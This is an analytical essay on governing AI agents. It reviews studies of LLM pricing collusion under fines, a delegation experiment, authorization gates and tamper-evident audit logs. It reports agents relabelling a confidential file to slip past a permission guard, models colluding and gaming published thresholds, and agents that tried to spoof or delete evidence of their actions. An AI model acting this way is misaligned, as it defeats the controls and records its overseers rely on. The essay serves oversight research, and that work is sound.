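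Over five rounds, a firm in a fully divided market gains about $1,778. A fine of $630 satisfies the published condition if it is certain, but leaves the firm $1,148 ahead. Even the top fine of $1,800 exceeds the gain by only $22. Repeated fines and suspensions raise the expected loss, and *S* is supposed to include them. A five-round suspension would cost a firm over $7,000 at competitive profits. But there were 12 suspensions among 180 firms (90 runs with two firms each), so a firm had little reason to expect one.

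All of this assumes that dividing the market is profitable, and the reported profits cast doubt on that. The two firms in an Ungoverned run earned a combined $79,829 on average. At the benchmark they would earn $2,889 a round, so their total equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. Firm 2's notice dates from round 25, so at least some runs lasted that long. In a run of exactly 25 rounds, the firms would have beaten the benchmark by about 11%, but in a run of 28 or more they would have earned less than honest competitors, presumably because they made too much of their own products. The study's "profit excess" of 26.63 doesn't measure overcharging, because it is the profit of a whole run divided by the benchmark profit of one round, minus one.

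Firm 2's last fine, $1,442 in round 11, is consistent with this. If the Controller charged it at the 100% rate, the firm's profit in that round was also $1,442, slightly below the benchmark, so there was no extra profit to take away.

If dividing the market earned the firms little or nothing, almost any fine would have made it unprofitable. The experiment would then fairly test whether models respond to penalties, but it would provide only weak evidence on whether the same penalties could break up a lucrative cartel.

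The firms' combined profit fell to $66,815 per run under the manifest, about $13,000 less than without rules, but part of that drop is the fines themselves. If each fine were $1,000, for example, fines would account for more than a third of the drop. The lower profit therefore doesn't show that buyers benefited, and the reported outcomes don't include consumer surplus.

### What the comparison isolates

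The Oracle opens cases when HHI and CV are high, the notices advise firms to diversify, and HHI and CV are also the study's measures of success. Firms can do well on these measures without competing. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Both prices rise to $70, as in a fully divided market, and each firm earns $1,500, more than at the benchmark. But CV is 0 and HHI is 0.5, so this run would fall in the study's Tier 0, "no evidence". The Oracle might still notice that the firms' quantities had become suspiciously similar, but HHI and CV could not reveal the problem.

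Competition researchers object in principle to inferring collusion from outcomes. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which studies trained trading and pricing agents, instead defines collusion by how agents would react to each other. Two firms with high prices form a cartel only if one would punish the other for undercutting it. To test this, an experimenter has to make one firm undercut the other and watch how the rival responds. The Cournot study has no such test, so it can't distinguish firms that stopped colluding from firms that never colluded and only became less specialised.

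The Institutional regime also differed from the others in several ways at once. Its firms paid fines, and every round they read a new notice with their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover. The study didn't test fines or notices separately, so strictly speaking, the result can be attributed only to the combination.

The regimes also differ in how much effort went into them. The researchers tuned the manifest's settings in the same market but describe no similar effort to find an effective prohibition. They fixed the manifest by its digest before the final runs, so they didn't choose the settings to suit the reported data, but this doesn't remove the apparent difference in tuning.

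The statistics are sound but limited by the small number of configurations. Treating the 90 runs per regime as independent gives a *p*-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the difference in mean tier. But runs with the same models resemble one another, so the researchers also compared the six configurations as units. Their permutation test calculates how often a result this extreme would arise if each configuration were equally likely to improve or get worse. All six moved in the same direction, which happens in two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so *p* = 2/64 = 0.03125. This is the smallest value the test can produce with six configurations, however large the effect. Even these six may not be fully independent, because the three mixed pairs reuse the same three models.

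Most important for auditing, the study never varied whether the manifest was published or the log was kept. Every Institutional run had both, and the firms read neither. A secret rule file with the same fines and notices, and no log, would presumably have produced the same behaviour. The result therefore supports enforced penalties with notices, but gives no evidence on whether published rules or auditable records improve conduct.

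An experiment can vary one part of a governance system on its own. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) simulated a mining settlement in which a tribunal decides why mine faces collapse. They ran it with and without a rule that each warning sign must keep a record of the reading it replaced, and left the agents unchanged. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases without the rule, and in 4 with it. They did not test penalties, but a similar comparison could show what a log or a published manifest adds to a system that already has fines.

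### Fines and prompts in later studies

Two of the later studies discussed here test fines and warnings in a related market, where firms choose prices instead of quantities, but none of the later studies reruns the manifest system. The two pricing studies report results on a scale from 0 (the competitive benchmark) to 1 (monopoly).

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and a prompt that led firms to price well above the benchmark. Without regulation they scored 0.57. A warning in the prompt that the market was under surveillance brought the score down to 0.24, and an automatic penalty brought it to 0.08. The penalty works like this:

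profit received = profit earned − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharge)

The probability rises with the average price, and the last term grows for as long as a firm charges above the benchmark, so the formula addresses profits that build up before detection. Garra took the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In Harrington's model of cartels, fixed fines leave the long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The manifest's fines fall between these two kinds of penalty, because they scale with one round's profit and rise with repeated breaches but don't account for what a firm gained in earlier rounds.

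The firms in this study didn't know about the penalty and saw only their reduced profits. A search of their notes found no clear sign that they had worked out the reason. This suggests that a financial penalty can change a model's behaviour without a published rule or notice. Garra calls the estimates exploratory because they come from one model with seven runs per condition.

Fines did much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acting as "Warden" chose the fines without a preset schedule. Two firms run by a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.44 without the Warden and 0.39 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. With three firms, the score rose from 0.15 without the Warden to 0.31 with it.

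The paper contrasts this with the Cournot result, but the Warden's instructions explain much of the difference. It was told to fine firms as little as possible and to leave their profitability almost untouched. Its fines took about 4% of the two firms' profits, while the profit from pricing above the benchmark was about 18% of what they earned without it. Under the deterrence condition, fines that small should fail. The average penalty in Garra's study was similarly small by the end, at just under 5% of profits, but only because the firms had already cut their prices. A firm there could avoid the penalty by competing, so the link between conduct and penalty seems to matter more than the average amount.

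The same paper also has the strongest evidence against dismissing prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in the Cournot experiment, scored 0.20 when its prompt asked only for profit. With an added instruction to avoid collusion, it scored 0.00 and its prices were almost exactly at the benchmark. Given the same instruction, the small DeepSeek model raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions don't reliably bind a model under pressure to optimise. Their data support this for three models from 2025, but it may not hold for more capable ones.

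The manifest was in force from the first round, so it acted on collusion that was still forming. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) makes this point about earlier interventions in general. It instead starts from markets where agents already collude and resumes the same saved history under each condition. Nobody has yet tried the manifest on a market that the firms divided long ago, which is the situation a real regulator would usually face.

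### A delegation experiment in which the prompt worked

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a different result on prompts in a different kind of task. A planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can choose a specialist at Alpha or a better one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some cases, an authorised clean-up of its contents.

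Sending the job to Beta always earns 10 points. The internal route earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on how much pressure the experimenter applies. Combining six business settings, four pressure levels and four types of scenario gives 96 scenarios. Four models faced each scenario under six sets of rules, for a total of 2,304 episodes, or 384 per set of rules.

| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
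|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short prompt | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

Without rules, violations rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. The Cournot study never varied the reward for dividing the market, so it has no comparable result. The two studies had different results on whether a written rule can stop agents from doing what it forbids. With the detailed prompt, agents attempted no violations. With the guard that checked the original permission, they attempted violations in 51 episodes. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the agent went on to finish the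 task properly.

Several differences between the tasks could explain why a prompt worked here and failed in the market. The rule about the file is clear, and the detailed prompt listed the likely excuses, such as that a summary or translation of the file is no longer confidential. The market instruction to "compete independently" doesn't identify which quantities would break the rule. In X's task, an agent could also always ask for approval and earn 9 points through Beta, so breaking the rule gained it at most one point. Each episode lasted no more than six actions, which gave agents little time to learn that breaking the rule earned more points.

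The study includes no penalties, so it can't show whether they work. Its guards stop a forbidden act before it takes effect, much as AMELI did. X also warns against treating the table as a direct comparison of prompts and guards, because the detailed prompt gave agents information that the guards' instructions did not. Only the planning agent makes decisions in these episodes, so they show little about how several agents behave together. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

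### Gaming a published threshold

All 22 violations under the weaker guard came from the same loophole. In a quarter of the scenarios, an ordinary change such as relabelling the file made its current permission look unrestricted, although the original restriction still applied. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 found that the policy blocked the route to Beta, relabelled the file and sent it, and the guard let it through. DeepSeek committed 18 of the violations, Mistral Small 4 committed four, and the other two models never used the loophole. In a further test on difficult cases with three more models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule under this guard in 25% of episodes.

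The agents' instructions had disclosed what the guard checked. X notes that a version without this disclosure is needed to find out whether the agents would have discovered the gap anyway. This matters for manifests because they are supposed to make public how rules are enforced.

A second experiment by X isolates the effect of publishing a limit. Four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system caps each request at 30, but agents know the limit in only one of two conditions. Among agents that needed fewer than 30 units, knowing the limit raised the number that asked for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when each agent pursued its own interest, and from 2 to 16 when agents were supposed to maximise everyone's welfare. Adding a sentence that asked agents to request only what they needed brought both numbers down to 0. Publishing a limit can therefore lead agents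 to request the maximum when they need less, but the effect in this experiment was small and easy to remove.

Firms have a stronger incentive to game the manifest's thresholds, because a firm that stays just below them keeps its profit. The firms in the Cournot experiment never saw the thresholds, but they did see how many "clean" rounds they had accumulated and could have found the limit by trial. Average HHI under the manifest was about 0.63, close to the 0.65 that the recovery gate allows. Firms may have settled just inside the limit, or the average may reflect a mixture of competitive and divided markets. The runs varied enough for either explanation, and only the round-by-round history could distinguish them.

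Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may invite gaming, and that a market of two firms leaves out contracts, private information, and the entry and exit of competitors. They want to test larger markets and firms that can talk to each other. To address gaming, they propose an adversarial exercise in which testers search for loopholes and designers close them with explicit changes to the manifest, using the governance log to replay what went wrong.

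Such changes are easy to review, which is an advantage over enforcement code that outsiders cannot read. But if a firm stays below the threshold, the Oracle has no grounds to open a case and the Controller has nothing to carry out or refuse, so the log stays empty. Testers would have to look for this kind of evasion in the market history instead.

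## How else can an agent's authority be fixed before it acts?

Fining an agent afterwards, as the market system does, is tolerable when the harm is financial and builds up over many rounds, but a fine can't undo the harm to a patient who has already taken the wrong drug. For acts like prescribing, designers put a gate between the agent's request and its effect, and the log records why the gate allowed or refused the request.

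The simplest gate compares each request with fixed limits. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one that checks every tool call (a request to run a function such as a payment) against a signed "passport" listing what the agent may do and up to what amount. The gate refuses anything the passport doesn't cover, signs a record of each decision and takes a median of 53 milliseconds. In a live test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one.

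This gate checks only the request itself. It can stop a payment above $5,000, but it can't detect a dangerous interaction between a drug and a patient's other medicines, because that information is in someone else's records.

### A prescription, from request to log entry

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* describes a gate that gets such facts from the organisations that hold them. If a clinic's agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled drug, for example, it can't issue the prescription, because only a separate program, the hub, has that authority.

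The agent declares its intent to the hub, which replies with a random identifier, `int-9d2e`, and a list of the attestations (signed statements of fact) the action requires. For a prescription, these come from the patient's health record, a drug-interaction service and the register of licences to prescribe controlled drugs. The agent contacts each source, which checks its own fact and signs the answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries these answers to the hub but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the sources' private keys.

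The hub verifies each signature, confirms that the identifiers match, rejects expired answers and checks that none is missing. It then applies a fixed policy. The interaction service must have cleared the drug, the licence must be valid and cover this class of drug, and the patient must be at least 18. For a patient transferred from elsewhere, the hub also requires its own earlier receipt for the release of the medical records. If every condition holds, the hub issues the prescription, or gives the agent a token that permits only this action. The log entry might look like this, with partly invented field names and values:

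```json
{"intent": "int-9d2e", "action": "prescribe_medication",
 "attestations": [
   {"from": "health_record", "age": 54, "transfer": false,
    "expires": "12:05", "signature": "8c1e..."},
   {"from": "interaction_service", "cleared": true, "controlled": true,
    "expires": "12:05", "signature": "b07d..."},
   {"from": "licence_register", "valid": true, "covers_class": true,
    "expires": "12:05", "signature": "41fa..."}],
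 "policy": "prescribing-3", "decision": "permit",
 "receipt": "77ab...", "previous_entry": "d90f..."}
```

An auditor can check the three signatures against the sources' public keys and reapply the policy. In the market log, by contrast, the operator's own program wrote both the judgment and the grounds for it.

In the published example, however, the interaction service's signed answer doesn't include the patient, the drug or the dose. Only the random identifier connects it to the request, so if the agent declared one drug to the hub and asked the service about another, every signature would still be valid. The hub could fix this by sending the details to each source itself, or by requiring each source to sign them.

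Other limits are harder to remove. A signature doesn't make a health record accurate. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each pass the policy. The gate covers only actions the organisation has classed as risky, and only if the agent has no other way to carry them out.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a Utah pilot of a chatbot, Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. Doctors review every order in the first phase, but the company expects to automate renewals fully. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that the patient has a valid prescription, but it asks the patient for their medical history. Under an attestation policy, the patient's own answers would not count as independent evidence of what else they take.

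### Permission can go stale

A licence that was valid when the register signed its answer may be revoked before the prescription goes out. The expiry time limits this risk but doesn't remove it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an $8,000 order that gets permission after a compliance check and then waits in a queue. If someone withdraws the compliance clearance in the meantime, the system must refuse the order, even though the agent's general authority hasn't changed.

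*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the decision to allow an action from the grant that lets it happen. The grant covers one exact action, including details such as the amount and recipient. The agent can use it only once, and the system checks current conditions again at that point. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. The trials covered a single type of money transfer, with the grants held in memory. The design implies that an audit log needs the times of both the decision and the action, because a correct decision can still lead to an improper action a few minutes later.

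### A certificate for each action

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes one certificate format for actions that different systems carry out in different ways. Publishing a file, for example, might be a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third. Without a common format, an auditor would have to compare three kinds of record. The software makes entries at five checkpoints: when it decides whether the action is admissible, when it opens the certificate, when it notes the agent's assumptions, when a person approves the action (if the rules require it) and when the outcome is known.

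The certificate lists who requested the action, who owns the policy and who approved it. It also records where the action's effects go, for example to a public site through an employee's personal account when a file is uploaded. A blocked action gets a certificate too, so the auditor can tell a refusal from a missing record.

The most useful field in Wang's certificate for an auditor may be the one that classifies how enforceable an approval was. In an ordinary log, "approved" could mean that the system waited for a person's consent, or that it imported a record after the event. The certificate has separate labels for a gate that could have stopped the action, software that only observed it, a decision enforced by another program, and an action that ran without a firm gate.

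Wang tested the design on 24 scenario templates, each replayed in four kinds of system, for 96 cases in total. In each case, the software had to allow an action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. It chose correctly every time, compared with 58% for fixed rules and 38% for a scoring formula. Without information on where an action's effects go, its accuracy fell to 87.5%, and it sent 16 cases for approval instead of 28. This information therefore seems to help the software decide which actions need a person's approval.

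The perfect score is weak evidence that the software would perform as well elsewhere. Wang works for the company behind the software, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Wang withholds the scenarios and thresholds. A quarter of the cases also come from systems that mainly report actions after they happen, so a correct decision to block one may come too late to stop it. Receipt completeness, the share of expected records that the software received, was only 0.516.

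This "proof" is a bundle of records, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a mathematical proof. In its example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000 in total, and each booking request must come with a proof that the booking will keep the total within that limit. A small program checks the proof and runs the request only if the proof is valid. The guarantee holds even if the agent is dishonest, provided that the contract expresses what the parties meant and the description of what each tool does is accurate.

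### Refusals that an agent or a person can act on

If a gate only rejects an action, the agent has to guess what to change. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an example of a more informative refusal in an office building with two tiers of rules. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 °C, and the tenants' agent may agree to one degree more in return for payment. A protected rule forbids more than 28 °C in any occupied room. Changing the protected rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature, because it protects people who aren't part of the bargain.

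At 13:20:00 on a summer afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay for a reduction of 120 kW between 14:00 and 16:00. Fifteen seconds later, the building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kW by cooling the building less. A separate program, the verifier, predicts a peak of 27.5 °C on the top floor, with an error of up to 1.2 degrees at 95% confidence. It tests ordinary rules against the prediction itself, and protected rules against the worst case, here 28.7 °C. The plan fails both, and the verifier refuses it at 13:20:19:

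```json
{"decision": "refused", "margin": 1.2,
 "violations": [
   {"rule": "occupied_room_ceiling", "tier": "protected",
    "limit": 28.0, "tested": 28.7, "from": "15:10", "to": "16:00"},
   {"rule": "agreed_comfort_band", "tier": "ordinary",
    "limit": 27.0, "tested": 27.5}],
 "binding": "occupied_room_ceiling"}
```

The field names are invented, but the contents follow Ghoroghi's account. The operator's agent responds with a plan to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kW. The predicted peak is now 26.7 °C and the worst case 27.9 °C, so the verifier accepts the plan at 13:20:47. The log keeps both plans, the tenants' consent, the refusal, the version of the thermal model and, later, the measured temperatures.

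The refusal lists both violations, so the agent can fix them together. Uchibeke's gate stops at the first rule a request breaks and returns only that rule's code. If a refund were too large and in an unsupported currency, the agent would get only the code for the amount, and after fixing it would be refused again for the currency.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how common this problem is when language models explain refusals to people. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which ruled them out. The model mentioned only the assets. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven rule systems. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one correct reason in full, an applicant who fixed everything mentioned would still have been ineligible. Asking models to list every reason helped the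 open models that had room to improve. An operator could also produce the list directly from the rules, as in the building example, and use a model only to put it into plain language.

Detailed refusals also have a drawback, because an agent that can resubmit freely could use them to learn exactly how far it can go. The revised building plan is within 0.1 degrees of the protected limit. Ghoroghi suggests capping the number of attempts and penalising agents whose results are persistently near the top of the expected error range.

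The operator can also appeal to human auditors. Thermometer readings show the result when the verifier wrongly permits a plan, but nobody can measure how warm the rooms would have become under a plan it wrongly refused. To check a refusal, auditors would have to rerun the plan on a more detailed model, using that afternoon's weather and occupancy.

People outside the system usually have less recourse than the agents in it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of agent systems and related designs, found only two that clearly described a way to reverse an action. The only clear way to contest an action came from general design research, not from a working agent. The review also notes that people can't challenge an action if nobody notifies them or gives them a reference number for it. In the prescription example, the clinic could print `int-9d2e` on the patient's paperwork as the reference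 number.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the act

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* describes Cognitive Core, a system that divides a case into steps such as retrieving documents, checking rules, challenging a draft conclusion and deliberating. It logs the output of each step. When a model chooses the next step, the system logs the choice and the stated reason before that step runs. A step called "govern" then assigns one of four review levels. Two levels let the decision take effect, one of them with spot checks, and two suspend it. The level can be raised but not lowered.

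The evaluation used 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. Two standard prompting methods, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, served as baselines and received the same case files and source documents. ReAct made one call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Plan-and-Solve made one call to write a plan and another to carry it out. The table shows how many cases each system decided correctly.

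| Correct decision | Cases | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturn the refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uphold it | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it back because the notice was defective | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Overturn it in part | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The paper reports headline scores of 10, 6 and 5, but its case-by-case results support one fewer for each system. In 11 of their 13 errors, the baselines overturned a refusal completely when they shouldn't have. Plan-and-Solve often did this after writing a plan that correctly identified the unmet criteria. Cognitive Core overturned one refusal completely instead of in part, and sent back another that it should have upheld.

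The paper puts more weight on "silent errors", wrong decisions that take effect without review. It reports none for Cognitive Core, 5 for ReAct and 6 for Plan-and-Solve, though its case-by-case results show 6 and 7 for the two baselines. The baselines had no way to flag a case for review, so any error they made was silent. Cognitive Core suspended 7 of the 11 cases, including both of its errors. A system that picked 7 cases at random would catch both errors 38% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that Cognitive Core can detect its own errors. The cases were also chosen to expose weaknesses that the design is meant to address.

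Even so, a reviewer could use the log to see at which step a case went wrong. The weakness is that a language model performs most of the steps, including "govern", although fixed checks can raise the review level. *Think Before You Act* relies on the model even more. The agent itself decides whether to proceed, revise its plan or ask a person, and it writes the explanation that goes into the log. In one scenario, it correctly asked for approval of a $45,000 order, because the rules require a person's consent both for orders above $10,000 and for any irreversible action. If it had wrongly concluded that neither rule applied, it would have logged the order as compliant.

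### Which design suits which acts?

| Design | When the rule is fixed | Who supplies the evidence | Can the action be stopped? | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market manifest | Before the run | The operator's Oracle, from public market figures | Not the first breach; suspension stops later output | The rule, case and penalty, against the market history |
| Attestation (*Governing Actions, Not Agents*) | Before the request | Independent sources with their own keys | Yes, if the hub is the only route | Each signature, and the policy's result |
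| Action certificate (Wang) | Before the action | The agent's software and human approvers | Depends on the system the agent runs in | Who approved the action, and whether approval could have stopped it |
| Two-tier constitution (Ghoroghi) | Protected rules in advance; ordinary rules can change by consent | Sensors and a thermal model | Yes for temperature, equipment and peak power; carbon is settled later | The refusal, the margin and the measured result |
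| Governed reasoning (*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*) | Before the case; the review level during it | Documents, and the model's own reasoning | Yes, if the system suspends the case | Each reasoning step and the review level |

Attestation works best for irreversible acts that depend on facts someone can establish beforehand, such as a prescription or a software release. It is too slow for routine operations, where a simple limit check takes much less time. When the risk is in the judgment, as in an insurance appeal, reviewing the reasoning can provide assurance that signed facts can't.

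None of these gates would have caught the market division in the Cournot experiment. Making 80 units is legal, and no independent source could certify in round 1 that a firm wasn't colluding. The evidence of collusion is a pattern in both firms' output over several rounds, so penalties after detection suit collusion better. A gate can handle some patterns, such as total spending under a travel contract, but only if the rule can be written as a running total or another condition that the gate can test before each act.

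The evidence for these designs is still limited. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* offers a proof of concept and two worked examples, but no measured results. Ghoroghi's building is an illustration in a research agenda, and its 1.2-degree error margin is hypothetical. Wang's certificates and Cognitive Core exist as working code, but their published tests are small and come from their own developers.

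A clinic may need both approaches, because each of a prescriber's opioid prescriptions might pass every check even if that prescriber's patients receive far more opioids than anyone else's. A hub could confirm that each prescription is valid, while an Oracle searches the hub's log for that pattern.

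## How does an append-only log reveal tampering?

Even if the Controller never edits its log, an engineer with access to the disk could change Firm 1's $560 fine to $56. An append-only log is tamper-evident only if an outsider can detect such a change, however it was made.

An auditor could use the log design published by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues to detect a swapped manifest, but not an altered fine. The only digests they describe are those of the manifest. Each log entry includes one, but it stays correct if someone changes the amount of a fine in the entry, because it is computed from the manifest, which is a separate file. They call the log immutable and "cryptographically keyed", but the paper describes no chain between the entries and no digest or signature over them.

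Agents may try to alter records too. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) cites the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Brömme argues that evidence about agents shouldn't come only from editable records in an environment the agents can influence.

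### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the digest of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = H(content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

so each digest depends on every earlier entry. Firm 1's three log entries could form the chain below. Real SHA-256 digests have 64 characters, and these four-character ones are made up.

| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
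|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 5: Active → Warning | none | 3f1c |
| 2 | Round 9: Warning → Fined, $560 | 3f1c | 9b27 |
| 3 | Round 10: suspension blocked | 9b27 | c45e |

Suppose the engineer changes $560 to $56 in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the digest of entry 2 gets, say, e08a, but entry 3 still contains 9b27, so the chain breaks between them. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to an entry that isn't there. The auditor can see where the chain breaks, but not what the log used to contain.

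A digest protects only the fields that go into it. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, lists nine fields for an entry's digest, including the agent, the action and the outcome. The list leaves out the policy version and the approver's identity. Microsoft warns that someone could change these without invalidating the digest, and plans to cover them in the next version. The list also leaves out the rule that the request matched, so unless the software copies that rule into one of the nine fields, someone could make an old decision appear to rest on a different rule.

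### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

The engineer can also repair the chain after changing the fine. They put e08a into entry 3, which gives entry 3 a new digest, say 71d4. Entry 3 is the last entry, so no other entry stores its old digest, and the chain passes every check. In a longer log, a program could update each later entry in the same way. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured about 48 microseconds per entry for their own chained recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder*. At that speed, an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute.

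The rewrite can be detected only if someone outside the operator's control has a copy of the old final digest, c45e. Such a copy is a checkpoint, and storing one with an outside party is called anchoring. An auditor who received c45e in round 10 can ask for the log a year later, recompute the chain and find 71d4 in its place. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in *aiAuthZ* for a chained log of agents' tool calls, where someone with privileged access could rewrite the whole database unnoticed unless the operator had anchored its latest digest externally.

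A checkpoint also exposes deletions from the end of a log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a test of a signed, chained log in which the checks detected every kind of altered entry but missed the removal of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the example, removing entry 3 leaves two entries that are still consistent with each other, but an auditor who holds c45e would notice that neither has that digest.

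Entries written since the latest checkpoint don't have this protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues draw the same boundary as Schneier and Kelsey (1999) did in their work on audit logs for computer forensics. If an attacker takes over the machine at noon, the morning's checkpoints still protect the entries they cover, but the attacker can log anything from then on. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries from before the takeover exposed.

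A checkpoint also can't show that an entry was true when the operator first sent its digest. Brömme, citing Haber and Stornetta's (1991) methods for time-stamping digital documents, notes that an anchored digest shows only that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time. If the operator changes the fine before sending the digest, the checkpoint protects the false amount. Checkpoints also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, because it has no digest.

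A chained log may not come with outside checkpoints. Microsoft's toolkit has a component for publishing checkpoints of its record of file changes, but in the current preview the component labels them "local" and does not send them anywhere.

### Keys, signatures and levels of integrity

Some designers add a secret key to the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* describes a log of people's decisions about halted agents. Each entry has an HMAC, a kind of digest that only someone with the key can compute. The paper's tampering experiment used logs of ten entries and five attacks, each repeated 100 times:

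- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an HMAC with random characters
- forging the first entry's HMAC and updating the second entry to match

The verifier detected all 500 tampering attempts, but the attacker never had the key. The logging program needs the key to write entries, so an operator who runs the program could probably use the key to rewrite the entire log. The trials didn't test this case or the removal of entries from the end of the log. The 100 repetitions add little evidence, because each kind of attack breaks the same check every time.

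The design protects individual decisions better than it protects the whole log. The person who lets an agent resume signs the decision and its evidence with their private key, so an operator who rewrote the log could leave out a decision but couldn't change its content or invent a new one in that person's name.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log integrity on a four-level scale. The last column of the table follows from the paper's definitions.

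| Level | Protection | Who could still rewrite the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone who can write to the file |
| 1 | Append-only, with no cryptographic link between entries | Whoever controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Anyone who can replace the file and recompute the chain |
| 3 | Signed, singly or in batches | Whoever holds the signing key |

Judging by its published description, the market log reaches level 1 at best, and only if something prevents people from editing the file. At level 3, an operator that holds the signing key can still rewrite the log and sign it again. The scale has no level for outside checkpoints, although a level 2 log with them is better protected against its own operator than a level 3 log without them.

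### Proofs about a single entry

To check one entry in a chain against the final digest, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. For an entry halfway through a log of a million, at 512 bytes each, that means about 256 MB of data. A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller by combining digests in pairs. For four entries with digests h1 to h4, the tree looks like this:

```
             root = H(h12, h34)
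            /                  \
    h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
      /       \            /       \
     h1       h2          h3       h4
```

Suppose the auditor holds the root as a checkpoint and wants to check entry 2. The operator sends the entry along with h1 and h34. The auditor computes h2 from the entry, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result equals the root, entry 2 was in the log when the operator issued the checkpoint. The digests h1 and h34 are an inclusion proof, which the auditor can use without any other entries.

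Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose that the log grows from four entries to six. The new root combines the old root with a digest of the two new entries:

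new root = H(old root, h56)

The operator sends h56, and the auditor combines it with the old root from the checkpoint and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 after the checkpoint, the left half of the new tree would have a different digest, and the operator could not feasibly find an h56 that combines with the old root to give the new one. Other log sizes can require more digests, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

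Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed data structures of this kind for tamper-evident logs. According to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), they showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, uses Merkle trees in public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and anyone can request proofs from these logs.

A dishonest operator of a public log could also show different versions to different people, such as one with a $560 fine to the regulator and one with a $56 fine to the firm's shareholders. Each version would pass every check on its own, so the regulator and shareholders would discover the discrepancy only by comparing their roots. Certificate Transparency relies on such comparisons, which engineers call gossip.

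Zhang's system, PunkGo, records what agents do on a person's computer in a Merkle tree. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof has 14 digests, or 448 bytes. The proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root, but not that the root is the original one. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner, so the owner's log is weak evidence in a dispute unless someone else has a copy of an earlier root.

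### Attacks on a flight recorder

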